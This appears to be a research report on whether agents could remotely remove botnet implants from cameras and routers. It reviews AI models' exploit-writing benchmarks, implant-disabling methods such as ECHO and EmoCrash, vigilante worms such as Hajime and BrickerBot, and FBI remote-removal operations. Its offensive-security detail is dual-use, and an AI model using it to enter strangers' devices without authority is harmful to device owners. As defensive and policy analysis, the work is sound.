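AI systems have done much worse on the kinds of device that make up many botnets. In a test by He and colleagues, five models were given only the catalogue number of each of 30 flaws, so they had to find the device's software, get it running and trigger the flaw. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. Only eight of the 150 pairs of model and flaw (5.3%) ended in success on the real software. In 45.3% of the 450 runs, the model instead built and attacked an imitation of the vulnerable device, which can't show how the real device would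 react. The test did not include the strongest models, such as Mythos Preview, and most failures came before the attack itself, so operators who already had the devices could expect better results.

Few of these studies measured side effects. *FORGE* criticises earlier work for recording only whether an exploit works, and *Ulysses* (2026) objects that existing benchmarks accept a crash or a matching label as proof. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) included side effects in their scoring. They asked 17 models to write exploits from public vulnerability information and had another AI model grade the code. On flaws that let an intruder run commands remotely, the best model scored 3.56 out of 4 for avoiding destructive actions and other side effects. The best score for safeguards against running on the wrong system was 0.41 out of 2, and four models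 scored zero.

HACCS would need those safeguards on a misidentified device. But Chen and colleagues did not run the exploits, so the scores reflect only how safe the code looked to the grader, GPT-5.2, which also had the best score for safeguards. Shehada and Qian provide better evidence because they counted real crashes, although they did not check whether a phone kept its settings or whether its other programs still worked.

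### Small risks across half a million devices

Even a low failure rate would disrupt many devices across a large botnet. If each entry has a 0.1% chance of disrupting the device, entering 500,000 devices would disrupt about 500. In *Playing for K(H)eaps*, the best stabilised exploit on a busy machine crashed it 0.3% of the time. At that rate, about 1,500 of the 500,000 devices would crash.

Failures also accumulate across steps. Suppose the agent has to enter a router, move to the camera behind it and disable the implant there, and that each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, all three succeed about 97% of the time (0.99³), so across 500,000 devices the agent would fail about 15,000 times. If it stops cleanly when a step fails, the device is still infected but no worse off, whereas a failed memory-corruption exploit may crash the device.

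Misidentified devices can account for most of the disruption. Suppose an exploit disrupts 0.1% of the devices it was built for but 5% of others, and that the agent misidentifies one device in five, roughly the share in the earlier estimate. The average risk is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.08%, so the agent disrupts about 5,400 of 500,000 devices. Making the exploit perfectly safe on the devices it was built for would spare only 400 of them.

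The averages are also based on an even spread of risk, but devices with the same firmware tend to fail in the same way. If 100,000 of the 500,000 devices run a version that the testers missed, and the exploit always crashes it, the agent could disrupt all 100,000. A small trial would probably expose a fault that common, but it is much less likely to expose a rare one. If each device has a 0.1% risk of disruption, a trial on 100 devices has only about a 10% chance of disrupting any of them.

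## How is an implant disabled, and what does each method leave behind?

Once the agent is inside the infected camera or the router in front of it, the agent still has to stop the implant. The agent can act on the implant's running process, its stored files, the entry that launches it when the device restarts, or its connection to the botnet's operator.

| Method | What it needs | What it may break | Reversible? |
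|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the running process | Enough privilege on the device | Another program, if the agent picks the wrong process | Yes, and the implant may restart by itself |
| Delete files and start-up entries | Exact knowledge of where this version stores itself | The device's ability to start; evidence of the intrusion | Only from a copy |
| Use the implant's own update or removal function | Usually control of the command server, plus any signing key | Whatever the removal code gets wrong | Rarely, because removal also closes the channel for corrections |
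| Crash the implant through a flaw in it | A flaw in this version of the implant | Usually only the implant | Yes, and the operator's next update may undo it |
| Block its traffic from another device | Control of the router or another device on the traffic's path | Legitimate traffic that matches the rule | Yes, by deleting the rule |

None of these methods fixes the software flaw or replaces the factory password that let the malware in. Either fix is a separate change to the device, with its own side effects.

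### Stopping the process and deleting its files

The original Mirai, which hijacked cameras and routers in 2016, kept no copy of itself in permanent storage, so stopping its process or restarting the device removed it. If the agent stops a harmless program by mistake, restarting the device usually brings the program back.

The agent can't stop a process that has more privilege than it does. If it entered through the camera's web page, it may have only the web page's limited rights, while the implant has full control of the camera. Nadji, Giffin and Traynor (2011), in *Automated Remote Repair for Mobile Malware*, avoided this problem by building part of their repair system, Airmid, into the phone's kernel before any malware arrived. A removal agent doesn't have this advantage because it arrives after the implant.

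Some implants survive a restart. Microsoft's *How to proactively defend against Mozi IoT botnet* (2021) reports that Mozi, a large peer-to-peer botnet of routers and other household devices, took specific steps to survive restarts on Netgear, Huawei and ZTE gateways. On such a device the agent also has to delete the implant's start-up entry, and preferably its files. Deletion is riskier than stopping a process, because an error in some parts of storage can leave a camera unable to start. BrickerBot, a program that attacked poorly secured devices, caused that kind of damage on purpose.

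An uninstaller can remove an implant but leave behind other malware that the implant installed. Emotet, for example, spread by email to Windows computers and then installed other criminals' malware on them. In January 2021, police in several countries seized its servers and sent infected computers a file that would uninstall Emotet on 25 April. Until then, the computers ran a modified Emotet that contacted a server under police control. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, suggest that the delay gave administrators time to collect evidence and check for other infections.

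TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the uninstaller deleted the service and the start-up entry that launched Emotet but failed to move the program file to a temporary folder. The file therefore stayed on the disk with nothing to start it. More seriously, SecurityWeek reported that the uninstaller left in place any other malware that Emotet had brought in, so a program that steals bank passwords could remain on the computer.

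### Using the implant's own update channel

Police replaced the Emotet malware on seized servers with their own file, and infected computers downloaded it as a scheduled update, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The police therefore did not need to break into those computers. Some malware has a self-delete command, which French and US authorities used against PlugX, a spying program.

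Using the implant's own update channel avoids several of the risks of breaking into the device. The implant already downloads and runs code, so nobody has to corrupt the device's memory. As with any seized server, the infected devices make contact themselves, so the police don't have to find them or get past the router.

But this method usually depends on controlling the command server. If the police seize all but one of a botnet's servers, the operator can use the last one to send an update that moves the implants out of reach. The removal code can also contain mistakes, and once it has deleted the implant, the police have no channel for correcting them.

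### How ECHO writes removal code

Preparing such an update used to take skilled analysts a long time, because each malware family fetches and unpacks code in its own way. *Hitchhiking Vaccine* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes ECHO, a system that automates much of this work for Android malware. DARPA helped fund it, although the paper does not name the programme.

ECHO needs only a copy of the malware. It runs the copy on a modified phone and triggers every button on every screen, because the malware may fetch code only at a particular point. Meanwhile, it records each relevant event, such as a network request, a saved file or the start of a piece of code, along with details such as the server's address and any decoding key.

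ECHO then builds a graph of the route from download to execution. Each event is a node, and a line connects two events when data passes from one to the other. ECHO finds many possible paths by analysing the malware's program code, but some of them are false. It keeps a path only if the recorded run meets a set of conditions along the entire path. For example, the bytes that leave one step must match the bytes that enter the next. These checks matter when malware downloads code from one server and ordinary data from another, because removal code placed on the data server would never run.

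The third step is to find out what new code could do from inside the malware. Compiled Java code runs with all the malware's permissions. JavaScript runs in an isolated browser window within the app and can call only the functions that the malware's author made available. ECHO checks whether any of those functions can run system commands, close the app, open another screen, show a short message or load a web page.

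Finally, ECHO produces a template for the removal code and instructions for packaging it. One test case was malware that imitates the Chinese video service Youku. The malware expects a web page inside a data file inside a zip archive, so the removal code has to be packaged the same way. The template for this malware can show the owner a warning page and then open Android's uninstall prompt.

### What "remediated" means in ECHO's results

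Zhang and colleagues started with more than 20,000 samples collected between August 2022 and January 2023. They kept those that at least six antivirus engines had flagged and that seemed to fetch and run code. After removing 355 false matches by hand, they had 702 samples from 22 families. They report that ECHO can remediate 523 of these, or 74.5%.

A sample counted as remediated if ECHO found a usable route for removal code and the researchers confirmed the finding by hand. In 470 cases the code could remove the malware, and in the other 53 it could only inform the owner, for instance with removal instructions. Removal was therefore possible for 67% of all samples. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Spy vs. Spy*, overstates the result by calling ECHO "75% effective at removing botnets", since the researchers tested copies of malware on their own devices and no live botnet.

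Results varied widely between families.

| Family | Samples | Samples with a usable route | What the removal code could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| hiddenads | 37 | 37 (100%) | Anything the malware could do |
| hiddenapp | 113 | 109 (96%) | Anything the malware could do |
| shedun | 94 | 67 (71%) | Anything the malware could do |
| spyagent | 46 | 31 (67%) | Show a message or open another screen |
| smspay | 35 | 12 (34%) | Anything the malware could do |
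| metasploit | 11 | 2 (18%) | Open another screen |
| smssend | 16 | 2 (13%) | Open another screen |

A few large families with high success rates raise the overall figure a lot. If each family counts equally, the average is about 61%.

Most failures came from the malware, not from ECHO's analysis. In the 179 samples without a usable route, the malware ran code or pages already stored on the phone, or let downloaded JavaScript do too little to be useful. The researchers confirmed by hand that the other 14 smssend samples could not receive and run remote commands.

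In a separate check of 40 samples, ECHO found 16 of the 18 routes that the researchers had identified by hand, and reported two that did not exist. It missed one real route because the malware's server was dead and the malware crashed on ECHO's substitute reply. It missed the other because the analysis ran out of memory.

The success rate also depends on careless malware authors. Of the 523 remediable samples, 416 did not check the downloaded code. The other 107 compared it with a checksum, a short value computed from the file, which they fetched from a server. Responders who control that server can supply a matching checksum. None of the samples required a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce. If botnet operators start signing their updates, seizing the server will no longer be enough. Mozi's operators already signed theirs, and whoever disabled that botnet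 in 2023 had the correct private key, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Who killed Mozi?*.

### What people still have to do

ECHO takes 5 to 70 minutes to analyse a sample, but the analysis is only one part of an operation. Investigators first need legal authority. They then have to seize the servers or persuade internet providers to redirect the traffic. If the connection is encrypted, they also need a certificate authority to issue a new certificate for the replacement server. They then adapt the template, test it, assess its side effects and wait for each phone to ask for an update.

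Seizing the servers may be the hardest part. The 109 remediable hiddenapp samples used only two routines for fetching code, so investigators could reuse the same removal code. But the samples connected to 54 servers, so investigators would need to control many servers to deliver it. Of the servers that ECHO identified, 53% were in the United States and 33% in China.

The owner may also have to take part, because an ordinary Android app can't normally uninstall itself without the owner's confirmation. Removal code with the malware's full permissions might still disable the malware without that confirmation, but the app would stay on the phone. Zhang and colleagues aim for "covert and timely removal" but advise getting the owner's consent whenever possible. HACCS had to work without any help from owners.

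The ECHO researchers expect the same approach to work on Windows and Linux, but they built and tested it only for Android. Cameras and routers mostly run Linux, and some of their implants accept new code or commands from a server. ECHO's Android results are not enough to predict how many of those implants would have a usable route for disabling them.

### Crashing the implant through its own flaws

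An agent can disable an implant by exploiting bugs in the implant's own code. DARPA told HACCS bidders that ways of finding flaws unique to implants would be "essential". A memory-corruption exploit aimed at the implant will usually crash only the implant and leave the infected device, such as a camera, running.

In 2016, researchers found a flaw in the part of Mirai's published source code that floods websites with web requests. A website under attack could send back a malformed reply that crashed the attacking process. The website's defenders did not have to find or break into an infected camera, because the camera had contacted them.

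Two Six Technologies' *Killing Mirai* acknowledges that this defence was very limited. Mirai runs each attack in a separate process, so the crash stopped the current attack but left the implant ready for the next order. The defence had no effect on Mirai's other kinds of attack, including the one that had recently made many well-known websites unreachable. The researchers tested it on three virtual machines, not on real cameras. They also published the flaw, which showed botnet operators what to fix. According to Radware's *Defending Against the Mirai Botnet*, two later versions of Mirai had dropped the web attack altogether, so the defence could not work against them.

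EmoCrash, a defence against Emotet, lasted longer because its makers kept it secret. In February 2020, Emotet's developers changed how the malware installed itself. Within about two days, James Quinn of the security company Binary Defense had found a flaw in the new installation routine. *EmoCrash* (Quinn, 2020) explains that a script could add one oversized entry to the Windows registry, and Emotet would crash when it read the entry. The script worked on infected computers and also protected clean ones.

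Quinn's first version, finished about 37 hours after Emotet's change, let the malware install itself and only stopped it from running. Worried that this would make cleanup difficult, Quinn kept looking and found the flaw. Before sharing the script, Binary Defense spent a lot of time making sure it would not harm victims' computers, according to Decipher's *EmoCrash exploit helped slow the spread of Emotet for months*. The script still had compatibility problems on Windows 7, and a team at the University of Frankfurt contributed a fix.

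From 12 February, Binary Defense gave the EmoCrash script to defenders around the world on condition that they did not post it publicly. In April an Emotet update moved the crash to after the malware had saved its files and created a service. The malware still crashed before it could contact its server, but administrators now had files to clean up. On 6 August another update removed the flawed code, and EmoCrash stopped working. Binary Defense's Randy Pargman told Decipher that the change was probably routine development and that Emotet's developers had not discovered the script.

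The flaw was usable for 182 days, but Emotet sent no spam from 7 February to 17 July, so a full campaign was under way for only about three weeks of that time. The EmoCrash script may therefore have been less important than the 182 days suggest. Organisations told Binary Defense that they had used it to find and stop existing infections, but Binary Defense gives no count of the computers protected.

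EmoCrash relied on administrators to run the script on their own computers, whereas a removal agent would have to break in first. Once inside, the agent could disable the implant by adding one setting, which is a smaller change than deleting files and can be reversed by deleting the setting. The agent would need a new flaw to exploit each time the implant's developers fixed the old one.

### Blocking the implant's traffic

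An agent that has reached the infected device's router can block the implant's connection to its operator without touching the device itself. This makes sense if no safe exploit exists for the device, or if crashing it would be dangerous, as with a medical monitor. DARPA noted that other small devices near an infected one could offer "unique vantage points" for this.

The agent's simplest blocking rule is to drop everything sent to the command server's address, but the operator can move to a new address, and a peer-to-peer botnet has no single address to block. Command servers may also share an address with legitimate services. Zhang and colleagues found 43 samples that contacted one small range of addresses belonging to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Blocking that range could cut the household off from unrelated sites.

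A stricter rule allows the camera to contact only the servers it normally uses. The agent would have to learn which servers these are by watching the camera's traffic, and might miss one that the camera rarely contacts, such as the server that supplies its security updates. The implant might still attack other devices in the house if traffic to them does not pass through the router's filter.

Blocking also conflicts with the agent's aim of leaving afterwards. If the agent removes its blocking rule when it leaves, the implant reconnects. Keeping the rule in place leaves the router with a setting that its owner did not choose and may never find, and the camera is still infected.

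Nadji and colleagues avoided part of this problem with Airmid, which combines a sensor in the phone company's network with software on the phone. When the sensor detects malicious traffic, it alerts the software, which traces the traffic to one app. The software can then filter that app's traffic, isolate or delete the app, or restore the phone to its factory settings. The prototype dealt with malware in under 10 milliseconds, though the researchers had written all three test samples themselves. An agent that controls only the router can't be as selective, because it can't tell which program on the camera sent a message.

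### Closing the entry hole

The best way to fix the vulnerability is to install the manufacturer's update, if there is one. But this replaces the camera's core software remotely, and an interrupted or mismatched update can leave the camera unable to start. Changing a factory password is safer for the device, but it locks out the owner unless someone passes on the new one. The agent can also switch off the vulnerable service or block the port it uses, but this causes problems if the owner relies on that service.

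The update that disabled Mozi in August 2023 used the last of these options. WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, reports that Mozi's activity collapsed in India on 8 August and in China on 16 August. Devices received a command over the botnet's own peer-to-peer network to download an update from a rented server. The update stopped the original implant and replaced its file, then disabled remote-login services and blocked access to several ports. ESET suspects that the update came from either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate.

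Blocking those ports may have kept other malware out, but it could also shut out an owner or technician who managed the router by remote login. Like the old program, the new one set itself to start with the device. Mozi lost most of its functions, but the routers were still running software their owners had not chosen.

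## What happened when self-spreading programs cleaned strangers' devices?

The police who removed Emotet needed its servers, but a self-spreading program, called a worm, can clean devices without using a botnet's servers. Welchia, Wifatch and Hajime were worms that entered strangers' devices and shut out at least some other malware. BrickerBot destroyed insecure devices so that no botnet could use them.

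### Welchia

In August 2003 the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Another worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster's program file, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patches, including the one for that flaw. It then restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to delete itself on 1 January 2004 or after 120 days, whichever came first.

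Welchia deleted Blaster, but Microsoft said Welchia did not always install the patch. Computers where the patch failed were still open to the next worm. Welchia also did not wipe out Blaster, and tens of thousands of copies were still active a year after the outbreak.

The search for new targets caused the best-documented harm. Welchia looked for computers by sending ICMP messages, which machines use to check whether another machine is reachable. Weaver and Ellis (2006) write in *White Worms Don't Work* that Welchia's fast, faulty scanner congested local networks, whereas Blaster scanned slowly. Citing an earlier report, they add that Welchia, not Blaster, disrupted the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. CNN reported in September 2003 that the State Department had shut down its network for nine hours after finding Welchia on it. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy write in *Modeling and Analysis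 of Worm Interactions* that the traffic also severely congested Microsoft's website, where Welchia's copies went to fetch the patch.

Welchia's author may not have meant well. Weaver and Ellis note that the worm opened a backdoor on each computer. They think it installed the patch to prevent a second infection and removed Blaster because Blaster made computers unstable. An attacker who wanted to keep control of the computers would have done the same.

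### Linux.Wifatch

Wifatch had been active since at least November 2014. It entered routers and other small Linux devices through Telnet, an old remote-login service, using weak or factory passwords. It removed other malware and switched Telnet off. Anyone who then tried to log in saw a message advising them to change the password and update the firmware. The devices exchanged descriptions of known malware over a peer-to-peer network so that Wifatch could recognise new malware. The security company Symantec estimated that Wifatch was on tens of thousands of devices.

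The White Team, the group that wrote Wifatch, published the program's source code in October 2015. Outsiders could then read what it was written to do, whereas with Hajime they had to reverse-engineer the compiled program. They still have only the White Team's word about its motives.

Published accounts describe no outage traced to Wifatch. This is weak evidence of safety, because an owner whose router failed would rarely learn why. Like the Mozi update, Wifatch could also lock out people who used remote login. A household that never used Telnet would not have seen the message Wifatch left there.

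### Hajime

Edwards and Profetis (2016), of the research group Rapidity Networks, discovered Hajime in October 2016. It began by guessing factory passwords, as Mirai did, but had no central server to seize. Its author instead sent orders and updates over the public BitTorrent file-sharing network, according to Radware.

*Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) contains the best measurements. After entering a device, Hajime blocked four ports, the numbered channels through which a device accepts connections, including the usual Telnet port and another that Mirai had exploited. But later versions of Hajime also entered through web ports, which they did not block. A camera that Hajime had entered through its web page could therefore remain open to other intruders by the same route.

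For most of early 2018, Hajime was active on about 40,000 devices at a time. On 24 March its author added an exploit for MikroTik routers, and by the start of 26 March the count had passed 93,000. In May the author added another exploit, for flaws made public ten days earlier. Thirty-one hours later, Hajime reached its peak of 95,746 devices.

The median copy of Hajime lasted about five hours on a device, which suggests that devices often restarted, lost Hajime from memory and were then reinfected. Herwig and colleagues could not confirm this explanation. Copies in the United States, where earlier research would predict fewer restarts, lasted less time than those in India or Brazil.

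Each re-entry also risks disrupting the device. If a worm re-enters every five hours and each entry has a 0.1% chance of causing a disruption, the chance of at least one disruption across 144 entries in 30 days is about 13%. In late March 2018, Hajime's author made one version survive restarts, which reduced the need for re-entry but also made that version harder for owners to remove.

Hajime, which supposedly kept the Mirai botnet out of devices, produced a great deal of attack traffic itself. When it tried a certain router exploit on a device without the flaw, the device could mistake the attack for a server's name and try to look it up. Herwig and colleagues found traces of 125 million such failed attempts in a sample of traffic at one of the internet's 13 root name servers, covering November 2016 to April 2018. They attributed 96.6% to Hajime and 3.3% to Mirai, a ratio of about 29 to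 1.

Hajime's author claimed, in a message sent to the devices, to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. Herwig and colleagues had recorded no attacks by Hajime when they published, which fits the claim but does not prove it. They warned that the devices checked for updates every midnight and that nearly all quickly adopted a new version of the core program. The author could have used these updates to make the devices launch attacks overnight.

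### BrickerBot

BrickerBot appeared in the spring of 2017. It guessed devices' Telnet passwords, then corrupted their storage, deleted their files and cut their internet connections. A destroyed device cannot pass the program on, so the attacks had to come from other machines. BrickerBot belongs with the three worms because it shared their purpose.

BrickerBot's attacks are well documented. A decoy device run by Radware recorded 1,895 attempts in four days, and the US government's computer emergency team issued an alert in April 2017. The number of devices destroyed is less certain. BrickerBot's author, known as Janit0r, claimed more than ten million when announcing its retirement in December 2017, but Janit0r is the only source for that figure. For comparison, Mirai held roughly 200,000 to 300,000 devices at a time for much of 2016. A running total can be far higher than a count at one moment,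 but a claim this large needs outside evidence.

Janit0r said the aim was to keep Mirai from infecting devices. Destroying a device does prevent infection, and it at least alerts the owner to a problem. But the owner then has to pay for a replacement, which may come with the same factory password. BrickerBot attacked insecure devices whether or not they were infected, so some owners lost working cameras that had never been used to harm anyone.

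### How fast a cleaner spreads

A simple equation from the study of epidemics describes a worm that enters every vulnerable device it finds:

d*P*/d*t* = β*P*(*N* − *P*)/*N*

Here *N* is the number of vulnerable devices, *P* is the number the cleaner has entered, and β is the number of new devices each copy finds per hour at the start. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as fewer unvisited devices remain. Starting from *P*₀ copies, the cleaner reaches half the devices after ln((*N* − *P*₀)/*P*₀)/β hours.

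With 100,000 vulnerable devices, ten starting copies and β = 0.8 per hour, the cleaner reaches half the devices after ln(9,999)/0.8, or about 11.5 hours. If it picks addresses at random from the 4.3 billion in IPv4, each copy must probe about 9.5 addresses a second to find 0.8 devices an hour.

| Time (hours) | Devices entered | Probes per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 95 |
| 5.8 | 1,000 | 9,500 |
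| 11.5 | 50,000 | 477,000 |
| 17.3 | 99,000 | 945,000 |

An operator who noticed a fault at 5.8 hours, when the worm had entered 1% of the devices, would have less than six hours before it reached half of them. The worm also sends the most traffic when few devices are left to find. At the start, one probe in about 43,000 finds a new device, but when only 1,000 devices remain, one in 4.3 million does. Without a stopping rule, a worm that had entered every device would keep sending enough probes to cover the whole address space every 75 minutes.

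A cleaner that enters only infected devices grows more slowly because it has fewer targets. If *I* devices are still infected, the equation becomes d*P*/d*t* = β*PI*/*N*. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 vulnerable devices are infected and the malware has stopped spreading. The cleaner then needs about 86 hours to reach half of the infected devices and six days to reach 99%. But it leaves the other 90,000 devices alone, so if each entry has a 0.1% risk of disruption, it would disrupt about ten devices, compared with 100 for a cleaner that enters every vulnerable device.

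The slower cleaner's peak traffic is also about a tenth as high, but it sends the same total number of probes, spread over six days. Finding 99% of any set of targets by random probing takes an average of 4.6 probes per address (ln 100), or about 20 billion altogether.

An infected-only cleaner has to recognise an infection from outside the device, which is difficult. *Model-Based Analysis of Two Fighting Worms* (Tamimi, 2004) describes a design that avoids much of this problem. A "passive" cleaner such as CR-Clean, written against the Code Red worm, waits until an infected machine tries to attack it, then enters that machine. The attack is evidence of infection, and the cleaner adds no search traffic because it doesn't scan for targets. However, it can't find an implant that doesn't attack other machines, and it still needs a way into the ones that do.

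### Racing malware that is still spreading

The calculations above hold the malware still. In Tamimi's model it keeps spreading while an infected-only cleaner chases it:

d*x*/d*t* = *axn* − *bxy* and d*y*/d*t* = *bxy*

The number of infected machines is *x*, the number the cleaner has taken over is *y*, and the number of vulnerable machines that neither has reached is *n*. The constants *a* and *b* set the speed of the malware and the cleaner. If *b* is no larger than *a*, the malware reaches practically every vulnerable machine before the cleaner catches up. A faster cleaner lowers the peak number of infected machines. If it also enters uninfected machines, it can stop the malware from reaching them all, but it intrudes on their owners' devices to do so.

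Tamimi found that a late start made little difference to the peak, but Weaver and Ellis found that the cleaner's success depended almost entirely on timing. They simulated 300,000 vulnerable machines and two worms of equal speed, and released the cleaner once the malicious worm had infected 0.01% of the machines. By then the malicious worm had 30 copies to the cleaner's one, a lead of nearly five doublings, and in the median of 100 runs the cleaner saved less than 3% of the machines. A cleaner released later had a negligible effect, and even one released at the same time as the malicious worm would be expected to save only half.

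The two results differ because Tamimi assumes that the cleaner can take over an infected machine. Weaver and Ellis argue that it often can't, since attackers commonly close the hole they used, and some exploits leave the vulnerable program unable to accept another connection. In either case, the machine stays with whichever worm arrives first. Hajime supports their view, at least for the ports it blocks.

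A cleaner that must start so early cannot wait for a person to approve it. Weaver and Ellis note that the best worm detectors of the time raised slightly more than one false alarm a day. If each alarm released a ready-made cleaner, a false alarm could send a worm across the internet when there was no malware to remove.

According to the equations in *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions*, the malware declines from the start only if the number of cleaner copies times their contact rate exceeds the number of uninfected vulnerable machines times the malware's contact rate. This assumes that nobody removes either worm by hand. With equal contact rates and 90,000 uninfected machines, the cleaner would have to start with more than 90,000 copies. A cleaner that starts with fewer can still succeed later, but only after the infection has grown.

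Scanning faster has diminishing returns because the probes slow one another down. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy model the effective scanning rate as *r*/(1 + *rD*), where *r* is the intended rate and *D* is the network delay. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, raising the intended rate from 10 to 100 probes a second raises the effective rate only from 5 to about 9. In a real network, the extra traffic can also lengthen the delay. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy also assume that the cleaner carries the patch, because thousands of copies downloading it from one server would amount to an attack on that server. Welchia, by contrast, downloaded its patches from Microsoft.

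In models that include the network's own defences, counter-worms help only in limited conditions. Liljenstam and Nicol (2004), in *Comparing passive and active worm defenses*, compared them with quarantine, in which network equipment blocks the malware. Widely deployed filters that recognised the worm's content protected more machines than counter-worms did. A counter-worm could do better where filters were sparse or blocked only known addresses, if its operators released it quickly and aggressively. Liljenstam and Nicol warned that counter-worms add traffic and increase the risk of failures.

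Nicol and Liljenstam's later paper, *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* (2005), measures network load in two ways, by the total bandwidth that the worms and the defences use and by the peak scanning rate while both are active. Both measures matter because the infected-only cleaner lowers the peak without reducing the total number of probes. The paper proves that the active defences it studies can be ranked by their power to stop a worm. It suggests that a company or government agency might use them first on its own dedicated network, which is a much easier case than a botnet of household cameras.

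### The argument over beneficial viruses

The dispute is older than any of these programs. In 1982 two researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto reported on worms that used idle office computers for shared calculations. Some of the worms became corrupted overnight and crashed machines across the network, and the researchers stopped the experiments. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994), Bontchev collected objections from members of an online forum about viruses and sorted them into twelve groups. Fred Cohen, who had defined computer viruses mathematically, was the leading advocate of useful ones. Most of the replies below come from Cohen's designs or from Bontchev's attempt to improve on them.

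| Objection | Reply | Does it depend on self-copying? |
|---|---|---|
| The author can't control where copies go | Enter only machines that have invited the program | Yes |
| Antivirus software can't tell it from malware | Give it a digital signature and leave other programs unaltered | No |
| It wastes memory, processing time and disk space | Keep one small copy per machine and end unproductive ones | Partly, because copying multiplies the waste |
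| The author can't recall copies that contain a bug | Send signed orders to update or stop | Mostly |
| It may break or interrupt other software | Keep it separate and let the owner check it beforehand | No |
| An ordinary program could do the same job | Use copying only for the few tasks that benefit from it | Yes |
| It changes people's data without permission | Wait for an invitation | No |
| Altered software may lose its maker's support | Don't alter other software | No |
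| An attacker could add harmful code and use it as transport | Make the program and the machine prove their identities to each other | Partly, because copying supplies the transport |
| It gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse | Condemn uncontrolled releases and prosecute offenders | No, since any intruder could use the excuse |
| Owners lose trust in their machines | Give them a full record and an easy way to remove it | No |
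| People think of a virus as something harmful | Call it something else | Yes |

Cohen's "maintenance virus" moved around a network deleting temporary files, but entered only machines on which the administrator had placed a file with a particular name. Copies that found too little work shut themselves down. Bontchev objected that anyone could imitate the file or alter the virus, because neither was signed. Each machine could also delete its own temporary files on a schedule, without a virus. *Are There Good Viruses?* reports that Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus and had not paid it.

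Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a virus. Cohen's definition was so broad that it covered a file manager used to copy itself, and Bontchev accepted that some programs that met it were useful. The best example was antivirus software that copied its updates to office computers when they logged in. Users who refused the update lost access to the company's network. Few people would call this software a virus, and the company owned the network.

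Hajime put some of the technical replies into practice. Its author issued 50 digitally signed update lists in about ten weeks, which shows that a worm can be corrected after release. But this answer to the objection about bugs makes the objection about trust harder to answer, because the devices' owners had no say in the updates and whoever held the signing key had lasting power over the devices.

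Weaver and Ellis argue that friendly worms are unnecessary, because anyone with permission to install a receiver for one on a computer could install patch-management software instead, which updates only the computers that have it. This argument is persuasive for a company's own machines. A reader who replied to Schneier's *Benevolent Worms* (2005) objected that patching was broken too, which is somewhat persuasive for home cameras because they often have no administrator.

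A removal agent that does not copy itself between households avoids the worst problems of control and recall. It still changes a stranger's device, may break other software there, and may be classified as malware by security programs. Bontchev answered the objection about permission by having the owner invite the program in, but an agent built to work without the owner's knowledge cannot ask for an invitation.

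## What have court-approved remote removals shown?

Since 2011, US judges have repeatedly allowed the FBI to send commands to infected devices without the owners' permission. Most of the owners did not know about the infection. These operations are the best field evidence on entering strangers' devices, because FBI agents had to tell a judge beforehand what they would change, and the Justice Department has published several of their affidavits (sworn statements). People chose the targets and fixed the commands in advance, and none of the operations used an autonomous removal agent.

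### From stopping malware to deleting it

In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut allowed the government to replace the command servers of Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords from Windows computers. The replacement server sent a stop command to the malware on American computers. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep resending the command. The FBI deleted the malware only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing.

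Ten years later the FBI deleted hackers' files from email servers without asking the servers' owners. In early 2021 hackers had broken into servers that ran Microsoft Exchange and left behind web shells, small files that let an intruder send commands to a server. In an affidavit released with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent argued that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove the web shells because the files had unique names and locations and some victims lacked the skill. The warrant listed each web shell by its web address. FBI staff were to open it with its password, copy it as evidence and send one command to delete it.

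The FBI agent described the testing in more detail than the announcements of most later operations do. The FBI had run the command on one of its own servers, where it deleted the web shell without affecting other files or services. The FBI had also briefed an outside expert on the code. But the warrant covered only the listed web shells and did not let the FBI repair Exchange, so servers without Microsoft's fix remained vulnerable to new attacks.

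### Four later operations

The table compares four more recent operations. "No details found" means that searches turned up no public description.

| | GRU routers (January 2024) | PlugX (August 2024 to January 2025) | Masquerade (announced April 2026) | Gootloader (announced November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Hundreds of Ubiquiti routers | About 4,258 US Windows computers and networks | TP-Link routers in more than 23 states | Over 100 servers, including hacked websites |
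| Way in | Malware already on the router | The malware's command server | No details found | No details found |
| Change made | Deleted files and blocked remote management | Triggered the malware's self-delete command | Reset a network setting and closed the hackers' way in | Removed the malware |
| Prior testing | "Extensively tested" on the relevant routers | Tested, with no figures | "Extensively tested" on affected hardware and firmware | No details found |
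| Data collected | Stolen and malicious files, and routing information | IP addresses and other non-content information | Evidence of the hackers' activity | No details found |
| Can the owner undo it? | Yes, by a factory reset or in the router's settings | No, but it deletes only the malware | Yes, by a factory reset or in the router's settings | No details found |
| Notice to owners | Through internet providers | Through internet providers, after a delay | Through internet providers | Through internet providers and response teams |
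| Side effects reported by officials | None | None | None | No details found |

### Routers controlled by Russian military intelligence

Criminals had installed malware called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers that still had the factory password. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, then used Moobot to add its own scripts and use the routers for espionage. According to the Justice Department, the FBI also used Moobot to copy and delete stolen data and malicious files, and it changed each router's firewall to block remote management. During the operation, the FBI collected routing information to detect GRU attempts to interfere, but it did not collect the content of anyone's traffic.

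The announcement does not mention changing the factory password. Blocking remote management keeps out hackers who know that password but still lets the owner log in from inside the house. Like the Mozi update, it could lock out a technician working remotely, although the Justice Department reported no effect on normal functions.

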